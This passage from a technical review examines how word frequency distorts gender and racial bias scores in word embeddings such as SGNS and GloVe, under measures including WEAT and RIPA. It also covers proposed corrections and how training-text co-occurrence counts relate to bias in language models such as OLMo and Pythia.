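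The SGNS objective doesn't require this distortion. In shuffled text, every pair of words has an expected PMI of zero, so identical vectors for all words would fit the expected counts perfectly, and every similarity score would be zero. The noise exponent wouldn't change that, and switching it off in the follow-up made no significant difference to how strongly cosines depended on frequency. The distortion must come from chance variation in the counts and from how training responds to it. Rare words have few and noisy co-occurrences, so their vectors are scattered, while the vectors of common words end up close together.

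Chance variation could also distort cosines between rows of a PPMI matrix, even though building the matrix involves no training. Suppose the positive values in shuffled text are all equal and fall at random, in 50% of the columns for "his" and 2% for "hers". A common target word with positive values in 50% of the columns would have an expected cosine of about 0.5 with "his" and 0.1 with "hers". A rare target word with positive values in 2% of the columns would have expected cosines of about 0.1 and 0.02. Both words would lean male, but the common word would lean much more. Running the cosine score on PPMI rows from shuffled text would test this, but neither study did.

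### From shuffled text to real text

In ordinary text, the vectors have to encode real associations as well as frequency, so the distortion could be smaller. In the follow-up, the researchers tested this by randomly deleting Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until the word occurred one million, 100,000 or 10,000 times. They then retrained the embeddings and scored 4,384 words by their cosines with "she" and "he". Random deletion removes about the same proportion of each word's pairs with "he", so apart from noise, the direct scores should barely change.

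GloVe's similarity scores changed a great deal, with common target words moving towards the more frequent pronoun and rare ones towards the rarer pronoun. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". With SGNS, only common target words showed a clear effect. Comparing "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor" gave similar results.

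GloVe's pattern may arise because it trains only on word pairs that co-occur. Training therefore includes chance co-occurrences of rare words but not the many pairs of rare words that never co-occur, which could pull the vectors of rare words together.

The follow-up shows that word frequency can change bias scores in real text. Its most extreme results don't apply to the usual frequency gap between "he" and "she", because they come from text in which "he" occurred only 10,000 times and "she" was more than 300 times as common.

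More recent work suggests caution in applying results from shuffled text to real text. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, trained skip-gram and GloVe on part of Wikipedia and on three shuffled copies, then compared each embedding with random vectors that had the same covariance. In the ordinary embeddings, a word's near neighbours spread out in far fewer directions than in the random vectors. This difference was at most 13% as large in the shuffled embeddings, so most of it depends on real co-occurrence.

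Neighbouring words in the ordinary skip-gram embedding also shared more of their own neighbours than random vectors did, and skip-gram trained on shuffled text reproduced 91% of that excess. But the shuffled embedding did so through hubs, which are words close to a very large number of others, and the embedding of the original text had few hubs. Quigley didn't measure bias and used only one part of Wikipedia. Still, a similar number from shuffled text doesn't prove that frequency caused the number in real text, so it would be risky to correct a bias score by subtracting the score from a shuffled copy.

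### When WEAT cancels the distortion

The shuffling experiment measures how far individual words lean toward one attribute set over the other. WEAT compares two sets of target words, so a shift that affects both sets equally cancels out. The shift caused by word frequency depends on how common each target word is, so it cancels only if the two sets contain similarly common words.

In an invented example where positive scores mean an association with female and negative scores with male, two arts words have true scores of 0.05 and 0.03, and two science words have true scores of −0.03 and −0.05. Word frequency shifts the scores of the common words by 0.10 towards male.

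| Common words | Arts scores | Science scores | Difference in means | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05, 0.03 | −0.03, −0.05 | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| First word in each set | −0.05, 0.03 | −0.13, −0.05 | 0.08 | 1.41 |
| Both arts words | −0.05, −0.07 | −0.03, −0.05 | −0.02 | −1.41 |

When each set has one common word, the difference in means is unchanged, but the effect size falls because the scores vary more. The result reverses when only the arts words are common. If the two attribute sets match in frequency, there should be little distortion to cancel.

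Names of different ethnic groups often differ in frequency. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) used WEAT to measure how strongly Twitter posts from 214 US metropolitan areas associated Black names with unpleasant words, compared with White names. The study drew on 1.12 billion tweets and trained word2vec separately for each area, starting from a shared model. The table gives standardised regression coefficients relating the WEAT scores to five other measures of racial bias. An asterisk marks p < 0.05. The standard controls include poverty, education and population.

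| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 |

All five relationships remain significant with the standard controls, but none is significant after controlling for how common Black names are relative to White ones. The proposed explanation is that negative words are rarer than positive words in English, and embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words. Black names are rare on Twitter in areas where few Black people live, so they end up closer to unpleasant words regardless of what people write about them.

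This explanation fits the last row, segregation, less well, because the coefficient is −0.12 with either set of controls and only its significance changes. It is most convincing for implicit bias, where the coefficient drops from 0.22 to 0.06.

### Proposed corrections

The simplest remedy is to choose attribute words of similar frequency, as Valentini and colleagues suggest. In the Wikipedia lists, leaving out the pronouns would lower the ratio of male to female occurrences from 3.0 to 1.4. The follow-up also proposes copying documents at random until the two sets are balanced, although copies add no new contexts for a word such as "hers". For comparisons between regions or periods, van Loon and colleagues recommend controlling for the relative frequency of the names.

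Ethayarajh and colleagues propose replacing WEAT with the relational inner product association (RIPA). For one pair of attribute words, it is the dot product of the target word's vector with the difference between the attribute vectors, scaled to length 1:

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

RIPA doesn't divide by the lengths of x and y separately, so a word whose dot products with x and y are equal always scores zero. Under the assumptions of the proof, the RIPA of an SGNS vector is the direct score multiplied by a constant that depends only on x and y. For GloVe, the result also depends on the offset terms. But if frequency affects the directions of trained vectors, the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" will include some of that effect, and RIPA won't remove it.

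Other corrections change the vectors. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, retrained GloVe after doubling the sentences that contain "boy". The length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Their method removes one principal component from the vectors before removing gender. They chose the one whose removal made the debiasing work best, without checking that it was the component most closely related to frequency.

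Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, rescale the whole embedding with a method called ZCA whitening. It subtracts the average vector and then transforms the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, while changing them as little as possible:

z = Σ^(−1/2) × (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix. The researchers ran the ten standard WEATs on seven models before and after whitening, and 22 of the 70 results gained or lost significance. In GloVe, the effect size for the largest set of White and Black names fell from 0.95 to 0.24 and was no longer significant. In Word2vec, that test and both tests comparing maths or science with the arts also lost significance. The association of male and female names with career and family hardly changed in either model.

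Eight of the twelve results that lost significance came from the tests with White and Black names, which would make sense if name frequency had inflated those results. But whitening weakens every dominant direction in an embedding, including any that carry meaning, and Ono and colleagues don't identify which directions caused the changes.

Another approach is to train embeddings that hide word frequency. One such method, FRAGE, trains a language model alongside a classifier that separates common words from rare ones, and adjusts the vectors until the classifier does badly. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, compared FRAGE with word2vec on about 520,000 US news articles. Based on psychology research, they expected conservative outlets to show more gender bias than liberal ones. The WEAT scores were 0.76 and 0.63 with FRAGE, and 0.23 and −0.15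 with word2vec.

The comparison provides little evidence about frequency, because word2vec had barely learned anything from these articles. Its cosine similarities had almost no correlation with human ratings of word similarity, while FRAGE's reached a correlation of about 0.56 on one standard test. None of the papers that propose these corrections tested them on a shuffled corpus, where the correct score is known to be zero.

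## Whether training strengthens the associations in the text

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, wrote that embeddings can amplify stereotypes as well as reflect them. Amplification is hard to check because the usual scores have different units. A direct score is the logarithm of a ratio, while WEAT compares cosines, so a direct score of 0.69 can't be compared with a cosine difference of 0.05. Correlating the scores doesn't help, because correlation ignores scale. The relational inner product association (RIPA) of Ethayarajh and colleagues avoids the problem because its expected value can be calculated from co-occurrence counts.

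### The value RIPA should have

With one pair of attribute words, RIPA uses the difference between their vectors as its direction. With several pairs, such as "man"/"woman" and "king"/"queen", it uses the first principal component of the differences, which is their main direction. It then scales the direction to length 1, and the score is the dot product of the result with the target word's vector. If the direction points from "woman" to "man", positive scores lean male and negative ones female, the reverse of the earlier direct scores.

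RIPA grew out of a method for removing bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted from each word's vector the part that lies along the gender direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, for one pair of words and an exact factorisation, this is equivalent to training on text in which the target word has the same PMI with both words in the pair. RIPA is the size of the part subtracted.

For a single pair, x and y, RIPA is w · (x − y) / |x − y|. The counts predict its value if, as in the proof about WEAT, SGNS fits the shifted PMI matrix exactly and every context vector is λ times the same word's word vector. The dot product w · (x − y) is then the direct score divided by λ. The counts also determine the distance between x and y, since |x − y|² = (−csPMI(x, y) + α) / λ, where csPMI(x, y) is PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y) and α is a negative constant that depends on the model.

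Dividing the dot product by the distance gives

predicted RIPA = direct score / √[λ × (−csPMI(x, y) + α)]

Ethayarajh and colleagues set λ to 1, based on earlier work. They set α to −1 because this gave the best match between the predicted and actual distances for their gendered word pairs.

In the earlier example with 100,000 word pairs, 2,000 contain "she" and 6,000 contain "he". If 200 contain both, the PMI of the two words is 0.51 and log P is −6.21, so csPMI is −5.70 and the square root is √4.70, or 2.17. Dividing the first target word's direct score of 0.69 by 2.17 gives a predicted RIPA magnitude of 0.32. If the trained vectors gave 0.50, the word's association with women would be more than 50% stronger in the embedding than the counts predict.

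### Which words became more gendered

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained SGNS on Wikipedia and compared three groups of words. They took the stereotyped words, such as "nurse", and the words gendered by definition, such as "queen", from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected. The neutral words were a random sample of other words that occur at least 10,000 times.

The experiment calculates RIPA separately for ten word pairs, including "she" and "he", "gal" and "guy", and "Mary" and "John", then averages the results for each word. It doesn't use a principal component because the prediction works only for single pairs. The table gives the mean absolute value of the words' averages.

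| Group | Words | Predicted from the text | In the embedding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |
| Stereotyped | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| Neutral | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

The first two increases are significant (p < 0.001), but the change for neutral words is not (p = 0.84). The female lean of "nurse" grew from a predicted −0.190 to −1.047, more than five times as large, and that of "housekeeper" grew from −0.132 to −0.927. The female lean of "doctor" shrank from −0.135 to −0.059.

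Because the averages ignore direction, they count a reversal as a change in strength. "Architect" leaned slightly female in the text, at −0.063, and male in the embedding, at 0.162. The calculation records this as an increase of 0.099, although the embedding reversed the lean in the text. Three of the paper's twelve example words changed direction.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that SGNS does not systematically make most words more gendered. Their result for neutral words is imprecise. The p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.06 to 0.05 for the average change, and 0.06 is half of these words' average lean in the text. Noise could also hide an increase. Random errors in the counts make the predicted leans larger on average, because the averages use each lean's size and not its direction. If training removed some of this noise and strengthened the real leans, the two effects could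 cancel.

The sample also contains only common words, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare words, whose vectors depend more on the counts of other words.

### Shared contexts and low rank

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increases to shared contexts. An embedding with a few hundred dimensions can't reproduce every PMI value, and its errors are systematic for words with similar contexts. "King" and "man" appear near many of the same words, so their vectors end up closer than their co-occurrence with each other would justify.

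A small invented example shows how compression can do this. The cells are direct scores towards female for three pairs of attribute words, before and after compression to the single strongest pattern.

| Word | she, he | woman, man | mother, father |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.2 → 0.64 | 1 → 0.83 | 1 → 0.83 |
| midwife | 1 → 0.83 | 1 → 1.07 | 1 → 1.07 |
| nanny | 1 → 0.83 | 1 → 1.07 | 1 → 1.07 |

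The score of "nurse" for "she" and "he" more than triples, because everything else in the table fits a general female lean. In the same column, the scores of "midwife" and "nanny" shrink. When singular value decomposition compresses a matrix with all cells weighted equally, the sum of the squared scores in a column cannot rise, so some scores can grow only if others shrink. SGNS weights cells unequally, so this limit doesn't strictly apply, but it still makes a general increase across the vocabulary unlikely.

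Words such as "king" suggest that some of the increase makes the embedding more accurate. "King" is male by definition, yet its predicted lean is only 0.058, compared with 0.200 in the embedding. The prediction may be low because texts about kings also mention their wives, mothers and daughters. Much of the evidence in the text that kings are men lies outside the cells that the prediction uses.

The same may be true of some stereotyped words. Writers tend to mention what is unusual, so "male nurse" can be a more common phrase than "female nurse" even where most nurses are women. Bolukbasi and colleagues still found "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male", and suggested that shared contexts can help embeddings avoid this problem. So when an association is stronger in the embedding than predicted, training may have combined information from more of the text rather than added an association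 the text lacks.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The constants λ and α matter most for the claim that neutral words stayed the same. With α at −3 instead of −1, the predicted RIPA in the worked example would rise from 0.32 to 0.42. Changing λ multiplies all the predictions by the same number, and changing α does so approximately. If the predictions were all 1.78 times as large, stereotyped words would show no average increase, and neutral words would have lost nearly half of their lean. The growth of the first two groups relative to the neutral words is a more reliable finding, because no common multiplier can explain it.

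The selection of words could explain part of the contrast, though. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated their analogies from embeddings, so the words on their lists already had strong gender associations in trained vectors. Similar training would tend to give those words high values again, whereas the randomly chosen words were not selected for strong associations. A fairer test would select stereotyped words using only human ratings.

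Another weak point is the assumption that context vectors are multiples of word vectors, which can't hold exactly. Even if SGNS reproduced every PMI value perfectly, RIPA could differ from its predicted value because of the formula used to measure the association. Using the trained context vectors of "she" and "he" instead of their word vectors would avoid this. The result should equal the direct score without λ or α, so a gap would be much better evidence about the effect of training.

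The noise exponent could also contribute. If the embedding used word2vec's usual value of 0.75, it would shift scores for the pair "she" and "he" towards male by very roughly 0.1 on the RIPA scale, which is enough to reverse a small female lean. Averaging over pairs with more equal frequencies would reduce the shift.

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the choice of word pairs to make little difference, because pairs such as "king" and "queen" should have nearly the same difference vector as "man" and "woman". Kresin and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, since the first principal component of such differences explained only about half of their variation. Choosing pairs is a bigger problem for words without natural partners. George and colleagues did not use RIPA for stereotyped adjectives, partly because the choice of pairs can change the scores considerably.

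RIPA also has no significance test. Judging whether an association could be due to chance requires knowing how often the words co-occur, which the trained vectors don't record. Ethayarajh and colleagues make the same objection to WEAT's p-values. A researcher who has the corpus can use the counts to calculate an interval for the predicted value, as with any direct score.

### From counts to language models

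In modern language models, a word's vector changes with the sentence around it, so RIPA is hard to apply. Researchers instead compare counts from the training text with the text a model generates or with the probabilities it assigns to sentences.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used percentages to compare a model directly with its training text. They counted how often 220 occupations appear in the same sentence as male or female words in Dolma, the training text of the language model OLMo 7B. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. They then collected more than 3 million responses from the model and from two versions further trained on instructions. The original model under-represented women slightly more than the text did, while the further training reduced the under-representation.

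The researchers discarded responses that mention both genders, which could account for part of the strengthening. Suppose each response contains two independent gendered words, each with a 60% chance of being male. Then 36% of responses are all male and 16% all female, so 69% of the kept responses count as male. The effect of discarding is probably smaller in practice, since gendered words in one response often refer to the same person.

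*From n-gram to Attention* (Kabir, 2025) compared transformers, the usual design of language models, with n-gram models, which predict words from counts of short word sequences. Bias in the n-gram models depended heavily on the size of the context window, while transformers were more robust. In tests that added controlled amounts of bias to the training, some kinds, such as bias about sexual orientation, grew disproportionately.

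*Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, from November 2026, compares PMI with bias at checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. It tests the one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose training text is publicly available. It measures bias with two benchmarks, StereoSet (2,106 sentence pairs) and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs). One pair describes Italy as full of "lazy" people in one sentence and "diligent" people in the other. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability after adjusting for length, so 50% means no overall preference.

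For each pair, the researchers calculated a difference in PMI from a sample of the model's training text:

ΔPMI = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

Co-occurrences were counted within 40 words on either side, and 1 was added to every count. When one PMI is subtracted from another, the frequency of the word they share cancels, as it does in a direct score. If 1% of the uses of "lazy" and 0.25% of the uses of "diligent" are near "Italy", the difference in PMI is log₂ 4, or 2.

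A model might prefer "lazy" just because it is more common. The study therefore controls for the frequency of the shared words, the sum and difference of the frequencies of the words that differ, and the difference in sentence length. It ranks the pairs on every measure, uses regression to remove what these four controls predict, and correlates the residuals.

At the start of training, ΔPMI and model bias were not correlated. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and significant for both models on both benchmarks. In OLMo 2, it rose sharply early on and then stayed fairly stable, including through the later instruction training. In the released base models, it was also significant for most individual types of bias.

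The paper plots these correlations as curves but doesn't report how much of the bias the co-occurrence counts leave unexplained. Squaring a correlation would not give that amount directly. If each sentence pair is scored only as stereotyped or not, even a perfect relationship with ΔPMI could produce a rank correlation of only about 0.85. The counts also come from a sample of the text and include accidental co-occurrences within a wide window, both of which could lower the correlation.

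The researchers suggest that models learn stereotypes along with the other patterns they need to predict text. In OLMo 2, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% to 58% in the first 7% of pre-training and ended near 60%. Across several stretches of training, its correlation with performance on a word-prediction test ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, and StereoSet's ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. But the bias scores and the test performance both rise early and then level off, so high correlations would be likely even without a causal link.

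Co-occurrence counts don't fully explain a model's bias scores, which also vary with the random seed. The study compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained on the same text but with different seeds, which changed their starting values and data orders. Their CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, although the counts were identical. Among 25 larger models trained on different mixtures of text, the scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%. On both benchmarks, the variance between seeds was about half the variance between mixtures. This comparison is rough because the models differ in size and length of training, but a small difference between two models could easily come from their seeds.

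Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, used the PMI difference to compare Spanish stories generated by Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts differed only in how they described the main character, for example as a blind person or a person wearing glasses. Because PMI is unstable for rare expressions, they grouped phrases with the same content words before counting. Phrases about becoming an inspiration scored 1.57, which makes them nearly five times as common in the stories about disabled people as in the others if the logarithm is natural. Phrases about enjoying the scenery scored −0.57. Determining whether training made these differences larger would require counts from Llama's training text.
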